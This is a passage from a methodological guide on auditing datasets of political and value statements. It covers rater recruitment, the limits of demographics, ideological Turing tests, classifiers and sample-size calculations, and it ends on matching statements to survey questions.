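The researchers took each group's majority answer and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance. In the table, "own" is the agreement between the two groups' own reactions, which is how well the predictors would have done by answering for themselves. "Predicted" is the agreement between their predictions and the other group's actual reactions.

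| Who predicted whom | General: own | General: predicted | Abortion: own | Abortion: predicted | Guns: own | Guns: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
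| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were both the least understood group and the worst at predicting others. On the general comments, average agreement was 0.36 for predictions about Republicans, 0.40 for Independents and 0.42 for Democrats. Republicans were worse than Independents at predicting Democrats, and worse than Democrats at predicting Independents.

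These margins are small, and Republicans predicted Democrats (0.38) about as well as Democrats predicted Republicans (0.37). On abortion, Democrats were both the least understood group and the worst predictors. The ranking of the parties is therefore weak evidence about who needs the most careful checking.

Comparing the predictions with the predictors' own reactions is more informative. On the general comments, predicting another group's reactions never improved agreement with that group by more than 0.04, and in two of the six cases it reduced agreement. The largest losses were on abortion, where Independents' own reactions were closer to Republicans' reactions (0.36) than their predictions were (0.15).

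Agreement among the outsiders themselves was often higher:

| Whose reactions the outsiders predicted | Outsiders compared | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats and Independents | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Democrats | Independents and Republicans | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Independents | Republicans and Democrats | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

On the general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans (0.49) more than either agreed with Republicans themselves (0.37 and 0.35). Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a moderation team made up of these two groups would make consistent judgments on Republicans' behalf but would often be wrong. The result was more extreme on the abortion comments, where Independents and Republicans agreed at 0.57 about what offends Democrats. This was the highest agreement between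 any two sets of human answers in the study, but their predictions had no relation to what Democrats said.

Checkers who don't hold a view can't replace those who do, even if they agree with one another. Dataset builders commonly report agreement among checkers as evidence of quality, but high agreement among outsiders may only reflect a shared stereotype, as it may have in PERSONA.

These figures are not a good measure of how badly outsiders would judge value statements, partly because the study has no baseline for the predictions. Republicans also disagree with one another, so six Republicans might predict the majority answer of six other Republicans only moderately well. The results on guns suggest that this is a concern, because agreement was close to zero for almost every pair, including groups reporting their own reactions. Values this low could reflect political differences, but also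 unreliable ratings or comments that nearly everyone rated the same way.

Predicting what offends a group is also a different task from recognising its views. A Democrat may not know which insults bother Republicans but still know what Republicans think about taxes. An auditor could test whether outsiders recognise a view by having them judge the same statements as people who hold it. Until someone does that for a given dataset, outsiders' approval is not a substitute for approval from people who hold the view.

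### Random panels and quotas

Before their main study, Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring crowd workers. Of the 117 participants, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. A dataset builder who recruited there without checking participants' politics could expect a similar mixture.

Three raters per statement is a common arrangement, and ValuePrism's first check used it. If each rater comes at random from the pilot pool, the probabilities are:

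- No Republican: 0.77³ = 0.46
- Exactly one Republican: 3 × 0.23 × 0.77² = 0.41
- Two or three Republicans: 3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³ = 0.13

Nearly half of the statements about Republicans' views would therefore go to a panel with no Republicans, and Republicans would form a majority for only about one statement in eight. Democrats would form a majority on 73% of panels. Rating more statements would not help, because the odds would be the same for each one.

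Larger panels are less likely to miss a group entirely, but they keep the same imbalance. A random panel of 20 from this pool would include six or more Republicans only 30% of the time, and six or more Independents only 2% of the time. The researchers avoided this by requiring six raters from each group for every comment.

Even when a quota puts people who hold a view on the panel, the other raters can outvote them. Suppose all six Republicans on a panel of 20 reject a statement of a Republican view, and the other 14 raters accept it. The pooled approval is 70%. The auditor therefore has to report the two groups separately and judge the statement by the answers of the people who hold the view. The other raters' answers can show whether the two groups judge differently.

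Six holders also give only a rough answer. If 70% of all holders would accept a statement, at least four out of six chosen at random would accept it about 74% of the time, so roughly one in four such statements would fail to win a majority. Six holders were enough for studying patterns across hundreds of comments, but they are too few to judge a single statement reliably.

Some groups may cost more to recruit than others. Stray and colleagues used Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals because their pilot studies had attracted too many liberals. They filled the places for liberals and moderates within a few days at $2.25 per person, then raised the payment to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. A dataset builder who stopped recruiting when the money ran out would probably have too few of the people whose views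 most needed checking.

### How little demographics predict

Researchers often describe their raters by age, sex, race and education, partly because recruitment websites already hold this information. Most of the evidence on whether these characteristics predict a rater's answers comes from judgments of offensive language.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) compared demographics with beliefs as predictors of how offensive people find online posts. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, some of them prejudiced against Black people, and then answer questions about their politics and attitudes. The table shows how strongly each characteristic was related to how offensive a person rated the anti-Black posts on average. The last column converts the published results to the share of variation among raters that each characteristic explains on its own.

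| Characteristic | Published association | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, on a standard questionnaire | *r* = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | *r* = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | *r* = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women compared with men) | *d* = 0.32 | 2–3% |
| Race (Black compared with White) | *d* = 0.30 | 1% |

Here *r* is a correlation, and *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 and White raters gave them 3.59. An auditor could have inferred very little about a person's ratings from race alone.

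The questionnaire on racist beliefs probably did best because it deals with much the same subject as the posts. The rows also overlap, since attitudes and politics are related. The result still supports choosing raters by their position on the issue, because a screening question predicts someone's judgment of a statement better when it is closer to the statement's subject.

Sap and colleagues repeated the test with 173 raters and 571 posts. For the anti-Black posts, only three attitudes had significant or nearly significant associations: racist beliefs, belief in the harm of hate speech, and support for free speech even when it offends. Although the researchers had used a preliminary survey to recruit a politically diverse group, 59% of raters in the first study were liberal and 29% were conservative.

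Later research with more data has mostly confirmed that demographics predict little. *DICES*, a dataset of judgments about whether chatbots' answers are safe, is useful for studying this because many raters judged each conversation. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents it as a way to study how perceptions of safety differ between populations. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations in the larger of DICES's two parts, with an average of 72 responses per question.

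*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each demographic characteristic explained. In DICES, none explained more than 1.7%. In two datasets of offensive language, the highest figures were 2.6% and 6.2%. Two raters from the same demographic group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

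Training a language model to find subtler patterns didn't help much either. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness by 2,614 people. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, a model given their age, gender, race and education predicted ratings better than one given only the text, and a model told exactly who the rater was did better still. For new people, demographics brought almost no improvement. The earlier gain came mainly from raters with unusual combinations of characteristics, which let the model identify individuals.

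Choosing judges by party may also have limits. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarises an analysis of eight datasets in which observable attributes, including political leaning, explained only a limited part of the variation among raters.

#### When demographics still matter

Small differences between groups can still affect an average rating. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat a rating as the sum of the general reaction to a text, a shift associated with the rater's group, and a remainder specific to the individual. Averaging *n* independent raters reduces the variance of the individual part from σ² to σ²/*n*, but doesn't shrink the group shift in this way. In an invented example, older people are 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to accept a statement, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 45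 points. One person's answer wouldn't reveal this difference, but the average of 900 older raters has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so a panel made up entirely of older people would give a noticeably different result.

Researchers found that giving language models the raters' demographics improved the models' estimates of how a whole population would divide, but not their predictions of individual answers. An auditor should therefore choose judges by the position they hold, then check that they are reasonably varied in age, sex and background.

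Demographics can also matter for particular statements. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) used four datasets of harmful language to test whether raters' characteristics mattered on their own or only in combination with features of the text. In two datasets, no characteristic had a clear effect on its own. In another, the only characteristics with a consistent effect were opinions about the particular comment, such as whether the site should remove it. This is unsurprising, because asking for such an opinion is close to asking for the rating itself.

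Some combinations did matter. For example, women seemed to react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution. The researchers suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate texts that contain slurs against women. Their method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed other combinations that matter.

All of these studies concern offensiveness, safety or similar judgments. People's political choices are easier to predict from their other characteristics, as Hu and Collier's comparison of votes and annotations showed. But an auditor who wants to know someone's position on the death penalty can just ask them.

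### Whether only members may speak for a group

Some philosophers and activists would object to choosing raters by their views alone. They would argue that only members of a group, such as blind people or Black women, have the authority to say whether a statement represents that group, and perhaps that only members should write it.

This argument comes partly from standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Those who live with a disadvantage may notice things about it that others have no reason to notice. A wheelchair user knows which buildings have a usable entrance, while someone who takes the stairs may never have thought about it. Standpoint theorists usually add that people gain this knowledge by reflecting on their situation, often with others who share it, and don't acquire it automatically.

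In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how others receive them, and that privileged people who speak for the less privileged often reinforce the hierarchy between them. But she doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, partly because this can be a way of avoiding responsibility. She thinks speakers should instead examine why they want to speak, remain accountable, and consider what effect their words will have.

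Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of group members and outsiders, and they connect this argument to research on disability. Autistic people have often wanted accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers speaking on their behalf have called for medical treatment. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind participants, although a newly blindfolded person doesn't get around the way an experienced blind person does. In both cases, well-meaning outsiders drew attention away from what group members wanted or could do.

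These examples make a strong case for having members of a group judge statements about their own experiences and needs. The case is weaker for political positions, because people from any group can hold them. A White supporter of the death penalty holds that view as much as a Black supporter does. But if a statement is meant to give Black supporters' reasons, the raters should be Black people who support the death penalty.

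One reply to the argument is that members of a group disagree with each other. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports 16,299 judgments from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries on how acceptable certain actions were and whether certain texts were hate speech. It measures agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On hate speech, alpha was 0.34 among Black, 0.36 among Latino, 0.44 among White and 0.45 among Asian raters. On the acceptability of actions, all four figures were between 0.52 and 0.57, so one Black rater could not have spoken for the others on either task.

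Members of a group can disagree with each other and still judge differently from outsiders. Santy and colleagues also compared each group's average ratings with the labels in an existing dataset on acceptable behaviour. The correlation was 0.76 for people from English-speaking countries and 0.54 for people from a group of African and Islamic countries. Sample size may explain part of this gap, because the English-speaking group gave 8,289 judgments of 300 actions and the other group gave only 316, and averages of fewer ratings are noisier. But it can't explain the whole gap, since people from the Baltic countries gave only 140 judgments and their ratings had a correlation of 0.73.

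Because members of a group disagree, one member's answer is limited evidence of what the group believes. A person's word is good evidence of their own beliefs, but people can misjudge their own group, as Graham and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating an identity as a fixed set of characteristics. An auditor who asked one blind person for "the blind perspective" would make that mistake with a human rater instead of a model. An auditor can avoid this by asking many members whether a statement expresses their own view and reporting how their answers divide.

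The members an auditor can reach may not be typical of the group. Most of the raters in the vicarious offence study were between 25 and 34, and the largest age group in Santy and colleagues' study was 20 to 30. People who answer surveys online are probably more comfortable with computers than others in their group, which matters a great deal if the statements concern technology or isolation. Quotas can correct the number of conservatives or blind people on a panel, but not the differences between those who join and those who never would. For groups that are rare online, an auditor may need to recruit through local organisations, although their members may also be more politically active than the rest of the group. The dataset's documentation should therefore describe the raters as, for example, "conservatives recruited on Prolific" rather than just "conservatives".

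## Running an ideological Turing test on the statements

Once an auditor has recruited people who hold a view, those people can judge the dataset's statements of it in an ideological Turing test. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a post on Econlib (2011), after the economist Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and said it could be tested.

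In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Caplan replaced the machine with a person pretending to hold a view. He proposed joining five randomly chosen liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. A voter guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so a pretender who got about 17% of the votes would have blended in completely.

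Caplan added that a fair test has to compare similar people, such as academics in the same field. Likewise, if a dataset took its holder-written statements from published essays and its outsider-written ones from crowd workers, a difference in ratings might only reflect writing skill.

Caplan's post contains two standards that can conflict. To pass, a person must state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", but the chat-room vote would reward sounding like the other five participants. A pretender who argued the liberal case much better than real liberals do would meet the first standard but might still lose the vote. The first standard matters for a dataset of the strongest cases, and the second for a dataset of typical opinion.

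### A procedure for a dataset

Suppose a dataset has about 80 statements in favour of the death penalty, written by people or models that may not support it. An auditor could test them in five steps:

1. Ask supporters of the death penalty to state their own view in the same format and at the same length as the dataset's statements. These holder-written statements provide the baseline.
2. Mix the two sets in random order and remove anything that identifies the source.
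3. Show the mixture to a different group of supporters, so that nobody judges their own statement.
4. Ask them the same question about every statement.
5. Compare the answers for the two sets.

The question in step 4 determines the type of test. In an *endorsement test*, holders say how far they agree with each statement. In an *authorship test*, readers guess whether the writer holds the view. Caplan's chat room is an authorship test. The 1972 study of hawks and doves, which Caplan called an ideological Turing test in a later Econlib post, was an endorsement test.

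The two questions can have different answers. A supporter of the death penalty might be sure that a real supporter wrote "I'd pull the switch myself" and still reject the sentence. The same person might agree with every word of a statement that sounds like a machine wrote it. The endorsement test is usually better for a dataset meant to show what people think, because guesses about authorship also depend on style. An authorship test makes more sense if the text has to sound like real people, as in a simulation of a chatbot's users.

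### An endorsement test on veganism, vaccines and Brexit

Brand and colleagues ran a large endorsement test in the United Kingdom. They recruited 600 writers through Prolific, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons for their own side and three for the other, which produced 1,200 arguments per issue.

Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each issue, rated the arguments. Each person rated 60 arguments on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), without knowing which side the writers were on. Each argument received ratings from ten people on each side.

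The researchers set two criteria for passing before they collected the data. The *absolute criterion* required a rating of 6 or 7 ("agree" or "strongly agree") from a holder of the imitated view. The *relative criterion* required a rating at least as high as the average that holders gave to their own side's arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writers and the side they imitated | Baseline | Baseline, rounded | Average rating of imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
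|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 6 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 6 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 6 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 5 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 5 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

The published figures for vaccine opponents, 49% and 54%, are puzzling. The baseline for this group rounds to 6, so both criteria should require a rating of 6 or 7 and give the same result.

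#### Why vegans both failed and passed

Vegans seem to be poor imitators by the absolute criterion, since non-vegans agreed with only 32% of their attempts, but their pass rate rose to 71% by the relative criterion. It rose because non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average rating of only 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a neutral rating of an imitation also counted as a pass. The average ratings support the more favourable result, since the imitations scored only 0.03 points below the real arguments.

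This shows why a test needs a baseline, but the vegans' success is still weak evidence that they understood non-vegans. Non-vegans rated arguments for veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than their own side's arguments, so a vegan could have done just as well by ignoring the instructions and stating vegan views. Vegans rated arguments for veganism 6.00 on average and arguments against it 2.27, so their ratings could be used to tell the two sides apart.

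An auditor can check whether death penalty supporters' ratings are informative by including real statements from opponents and deliberate distortions. If supporters rate these as highly as the baseline statements, their approval of the dataset's statements is weak evidence that those statements represent their views.

#### Problems with the pass rates

Rounding makes the relative criterion fragile. If non-vegans had rated their own side's arguments just 0.01 points higher, the threshold would have been 5 instead of 4, and the vegans' pass rate would have been between 32% and 71%.

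Comparing the ratings directly is better. On average, people who held the view rated the imitations below the real arguments in all six cases. The gap was about a quarter of a point for Brexit, 0.57 points for imitations of vaccine opponents, and 0.75 points (about half a standard deviation) for imitations of vaccine supporters.

Brand and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding was high on all three issues, though they say readers could see the pass rates as either a surprising success or a surprising failure. The table of pass rates doesn't settle this because it leaves out the rate for real arguments. The imitations' 54% would be close if vaccine supporters gave a 6 or 7 to 60% of their own side's arguments, but much worse if they gave it to 80%. An auditor should report the pass rates for both imitations and real arguments.

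The baseline may also have been too low, which would make it easier for imitations to pass. Even for their own side, the writers weren't asked for their own reasons. Vegans, for example, had to imagine chatting with "someone who is vegan" and list three reasons that person might give. Since people hold stereotypes of their own side, other vegans may have found some of these arguments less acceptable than the writers' own reasons would have been.

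#### What the researchers removed

The researchers edited the arguments before anyone rated them, because many contained sarcastic or insulting remarks about the other side that would have revealed the writer was an outsider. For example, one writer described a vaccine opponent as "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic or have trackers in them. The researchers changed this to "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me."

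Editing the arguments was reasonable in a study of whether people know their opponents' reasons, but it would hide some of the strawmanning in raw text. The edited sentence still attributes an odd belief to vaccine opponents, but without the contempt. The pass rates therefore apply to the edited arguments, not to what people originally wrote.

The researchers also put every argument in the first person, so "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles." A vaccine opponent who isn't afraid of needles might accept the first version as a reason some people have, but could not truthfully agree with the second. An auditor should therefore ask people who hold the view to judge the exact wording that the dataset will contain, after the builder has made any edits.

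#### Whether experience helped

Brand and colleagues expected people to do better if they often read about an issue or discussed it with opponents, but found no evidence of this. On veganism, people who did so more often were less likely to pass under the absolute criterion. This may be partly because vegans read and talk about veganism more than others do, and vegans had the harder task under that criterion.

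### An authorship test on Democrats and Republicans

Experimental History reports an authorship test by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, who collected the data in 2019. They recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to complete either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because…" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because…" in at least 100 words, so about half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers.

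Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed whether each was real or fake, for a bonus of up to $4. They did no better than chance, even with statements presented as coming from their own party.

#### Measuring how well readers can tell

The researchers used a measure called *d-prime*, written *d′*, which separates the ability to tell real statements from fake ones from a general tendency to answer "real". If *H* is the share of real statements that readers call real, and *F* is the share of fake statements that they call real, then

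*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.7) is 0.52 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose one group of readers calls 90% of the real statements and 70% of the fake ones real. Their *d′* is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. A second group calls 60% of the real statements and 40% of the fake ones real, so their *d′* is 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51. With equal numbers of real and fake statements, both groups are right 60% of the time, but the first group is better at telling them apart and loses some accuracy by answering "real" too often. A third group that calls 65% of both kinds real has a *d′* of 0.

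In the experiment, *d′* was close to 0 for both parties, and readers said "real" too often. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

#### Why readers couldn't tell

One explanation is that the writers understood the other party well. Readers also rated how strongly each writer seemed to identify with the party, and the fake statements seemed just as partisan as the real ones. If the fake statements had mostly been wild exaggerations or half-hearted imitations, their ratings would probably have been higher or lower than those of the real ones.

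Another explanation is that people are bad at spotting lies of any kind. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) describes decades of research in which people did little better than chance at judging whether statements were truthful, perhaps because they presume that others are honest. Readers who presume honesty would accept many fake statements even if the writers understood the other party poorly.

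The task may also have been too easy for the writers. A reader of the post objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and asked how a paragraph is much different. Most Americans know which party wants to restrict immigration, and a writer can fill 100 words with such familiar positions. The experiment shows that people can write a passable general statement of party loyalty, but they might do less well explaining a particular view on bail or farm subsidies.

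Readers were also no better at judging statements from their own party than statements from the other one. This removes much of the benefit of recruiting people who hold a view for an authorship test. They are still useful in an endorsement test, where they only have to say what they think, because outsiders can't do that for them.

#### What a classifier found

The researchers then tested whether software could distinguish the real statements from the fake ones. Several methods failed, but one based on lasso regression, which selects a limited set of useful features, was right about 70% of the time. Adding BERT, an early language model, improved the result. If the 70% classifier made both kinds of error equally often, its *d′* would be about 1.05. The real and fake statements therefore differed in ways that readers couldn't see.

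The post doesn't identify the features that gave the fake statements away, and some may have been as trivial as length. Loconte and colleagues used a collection of 2,500 opinions on five topics. Half of the opinions were false, and these averaged 51 words, while the true ones averaged 67. If the lengths were normally distributed, someone could classify about 60% of them correctly just by counting words.

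An auditor who uses a classifier should therefore match the two sets for length, then look at the words and themes that still distinguish them. It would be useful to know that holders mention victims' families three times as often as the dataset's statements do, but probably not that they make more spelling mistakes. Keeping all of each writer's texts in either the training data or the test data, as Loconte and colleagues did, also stops the classifier from succeeding by recognising individual styles.

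The gap between readers and software can be even wider for text by language models. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed 403 Japanese adults eight comments on public policy, seven by language models and one by a person. Only 45% thought a human had written the person's comment, while 59% thought a human had written the one by OpenAI's o1. A classifier using features such as function words and phrase patterns sorted 450 comments with 99.8% accuracy. Readers saw only one comment from each source, so their ratings may reflect those particular texts, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on those eight comments.

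A classifier may therefore separate model-written statements from the baseline almost perfectly by their style, even if every statement is faithful. Readers who recognise a model's style may likewise reject a faithful statement as fake, so neither result would show the auditor whether the statements represent the view accurately.

### Letting holders ask the questions

In the experiments on parties and on the three British issues, the writers could choose what to say and avoid anything they didn't know. Sociologists at Cardiff University developed a harder version of the test called the Imitation Game. *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2021) used it to test how well non-religious students in seven European countries could pass as Christians.

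Practising Christians wrote the questions. One Christian and one pretender answered them, and other Christians judged which was which and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A judgment counted as right or wrong only if the confidence was 3 or 4, and otherwise as "don't know". The pass rate was

1 − (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + don't know)

For example, if 55 of 100 judgments are right, 15 are wrong and 30 are "don't know", the pass rate is 1 − (55 − 15)/100, or 60%. It reaches 100% when there are as many wrong judgments as right ones.

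Pass rates were above 90% in Palermo and Wrocław, and mostly between 50% and 75% elsewhere. In Rotterdam they were 24% on the first visit and 17% a year later. Evans and colleagues had expected high rates in Italy and Poland, where even non-religious people constantly encounter Catholicism, but not such low rates in Rotterdam. They later suggested that many of the Christian students there came from orthodox Protestant communities that have their own schools, newspaper and political party, so outsiders rarely learn how members think.

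The participants were students, the researchers changed the procedure as they went along, and in Budapest the rate fell from above 75% to 59% between visits. Even so, the Rotterdam result shows that a group's own members can catch most pretenders when they choose the questions. Democrats and Republicans succeeded at imitating each other, but outsiders may be less successful at imitating groups they know less about.

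An auditor can use this method without arranging live conversations, because Evans and colleagues gave most of the pretenders the Christians' questions in an online survey. Supporters of the death penalty could write questions such as "What should happen if new evidence appears after the sentence?" The people or models that wrote the dataset would answer them alongside real supporters, and other supporters would judge the pairs of answers.

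Live questioning may make pretenders easier to catch, since the judge can follow up a vague answer. The best comparison comes from tests of whether people can recognise AI. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people who questioned a person or a model themselves were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for people who only read the conversations. The questioners came from social media and the readers were psychology students, so questioning may not explain the whole difference. Models have also improved since then, as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports.

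However, follow-up questions can only be put to the writer, so they test the writer more than the statements. A writer who would fail an interview may still have written some accurate statements. The method is most useful for choosing writers before they start, or for checking a synthetic respondent that will have to hold conversations. People who hold the views should judge existing statements as written.

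### Length and rewards

The baseline statements should match the dataset's in length, even if longer texts would make a more demanding test. Experimental History suggests that pretenders might fail if they had to write 1,000 words, but that real partisans might also struggle to sound convincing at that length. An auditor of IBM's arguments would ask holders to write 35 to 210 characters.

Rewards affect what people write and how they judge. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 American students argued for their own or the opposite side of an issue, either in an essay or in a 25-minute online debate. The researchers wanted to reduce hostility between opponents. Students could earn $24, or the equivalent in course credit, if most judges found them both persuasive and authentic.

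Rewarding writers for persuasiveness makes sense if the statements are meant to make the strongest case for a view. If they are meant to show typical opinion, the reward encourages writers to argue better than the people who hold the view would, which produces an iron man. The bonus in Experimental History's experiment suits typical opinion better because it depended only on whether the writer seemed to really hold the view.

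Gamba and colleagues also paid judges $3 when their verdict about who was pretending matched the majority's. Under that rule, a judge who correctly recognises an unusual holder as real misses out on the $3 if most judges disagree. In an authorship test, the auditor knows who wrote each statement and can pay for correct answers instead. An endorsement test has no correct answers, so a fixed payment is better, with some attention checks. Brand and colleagues paid £1.75 for about ten minutes and excluded people who failed two such checks.

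The experiment also gives a reason to record writers' positions before they start. Students who wrote an essay for the opposite side moved about 0.9 points towards it on a five-point scale, and most of the change remained about two weeks later. If an auditor asked for positions only after the writing, some outsiders could be counted as holders of the view they were asked to imitate.

Some students also used language models to prepare. This would be a serious problem in a baseline for a model-written dataset, because the auditor would partly be comparing one model's text with another's. Asking holders to speak their answers or write them under supervision would reduce the risk.

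### How many statements and raters

Suppose supporters of the death penalty accept 80% of holder-written statements, and the auditor wants to detect a drop to 70% for the dataset's statements. For an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent ratings needed for each set is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

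With *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.7, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

Ratings of the same statement aren't independent, because most raters will rate a bad statement poorly. If *m* people rate each statement and the correlation between their ratings is *ρ*, the auditor has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The table uses *ρ* = 0.2.

| Raters per statement | Statements needed in each set | Total ratings for both sets |
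|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 580 |
| 5 | 105 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 82 | 1,640 |
| 20 | 70 | 2,800 |

Adding statements is more efficient than adding raters, as long as there are more statements to test. With only about 80 in the dataset, the auditor would need roughly ten raters per statement. If every rater judged 16 statements, that would take about 103 supporters. Giving each supporter more statements would reduce this number, but the results would then depend more on which supporters were chosen. Each rater should see statements from both sets, so that generous and strict raters affect both sets alike.

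The dataset's statements may be worse than the baseline even if a test finds no significant difference. Suppose supporters accept 80% of the holder-written statements and 76% of the dataset's, with 82 statements in each set and ten raters for each statement. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from about −3 to +11 percentage points, so the auditor can't rule out that the two sets are equally acceptable, or that the dataset's statements are 10 points worse.

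The auditor should decide in advance how large a shortfall is tolerable. If the limit is 10 points, the dataset passes only if the whole interval lies below 10. Here it doesn't, so the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more ratings. Without this requirement, a dataset could pass just because the test was too small to detect a shortfall.

These numbers are for judging a whole set of statements. An auditor would need about 81 raters to estimate a single statement's acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points if the true rate is 70%. Ten raters are enough to flag statements for a closer look, but not to reject one because six raters accepted it instead of eight.

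### What a pass cannot show

A statement can pass even if it has little content. Nearly every supporter of the death penalty would agree that "Murder is a terrible crime and the law should take it seriously", but so would nearly every opponent. A reader in an authorship test would have no reason to think it was fake. A dataset full of such sentences could score above the baseline, because real people tend to include specific claims that others on their side reject.

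Ratings from opponents can help find these platitudes, but they shouldn't decide which statements to delete. Some accurate statements, like the one in TwinViews about parents' freedom to choose, appeal to values that both sides share. Asking holders a second question, such as "Does this give an important reason for your view?", is better. A supporter can agree that murder is terrible and still answer no.

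An iron man may also pass an endorsement test. Brand and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that a critic should restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent wishes they had put it that way. People who hold the view might endorse such a statement even if none of them would have said it. An authorship test is more likely to catch an iron man, because the statement may sound too polished or careful.

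Both tests can also miss a weak man, because people who hold a view may accept a reason that isn't their main one. If 60 of the 80 statements were about saving money, each one could pass, and the dataset would still misrepresent why people support the death penalty.

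## Comparing the statements with surveys and with the range of real opinion

An endorsement test shows whether people who hold a view accept a statement of it, but not how common the view is or whether the statements together fairly represent what people think. Surveys can help estimate how common a view is. To judge the whole set of statements, an auditor has to compare it with the range of views people hold.

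### Matching a statement to a survey question

An auditor can match a statement to a survey in three steps:

1. Split the statement into its separate claims.
2. For each claim, find a survey question that pollsters put to the people named in the dataset's label.
3. Work out how the claim relates to the survey answer.

The third step matters because a survey question rarely has the same wording as the statement. If everyone who accepts the claim would also give a certain survey answer, agreement with the claim can't be higher than the share of people giving that answer. If everyone who gives the answer would also accept the claim, agreement can't be lower than that share. The share is a direct estimate of agreement only when both conditions are true.

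The table shows two example pairs from TwinViews, partly paraphrased. When Fulay and colleagues audited the dataset, they checked which side each statement suited, but not how many people on that side agreed with it.

| Topic | Left-leaning statement | Right-leaning statement |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ rights | LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as everyone else. | Marriage is only for a man and a woman, and LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values". |
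| Abortion | Women should have a right to choose an abortion. | Abortion should be against the law and "considered as taking a human life". |

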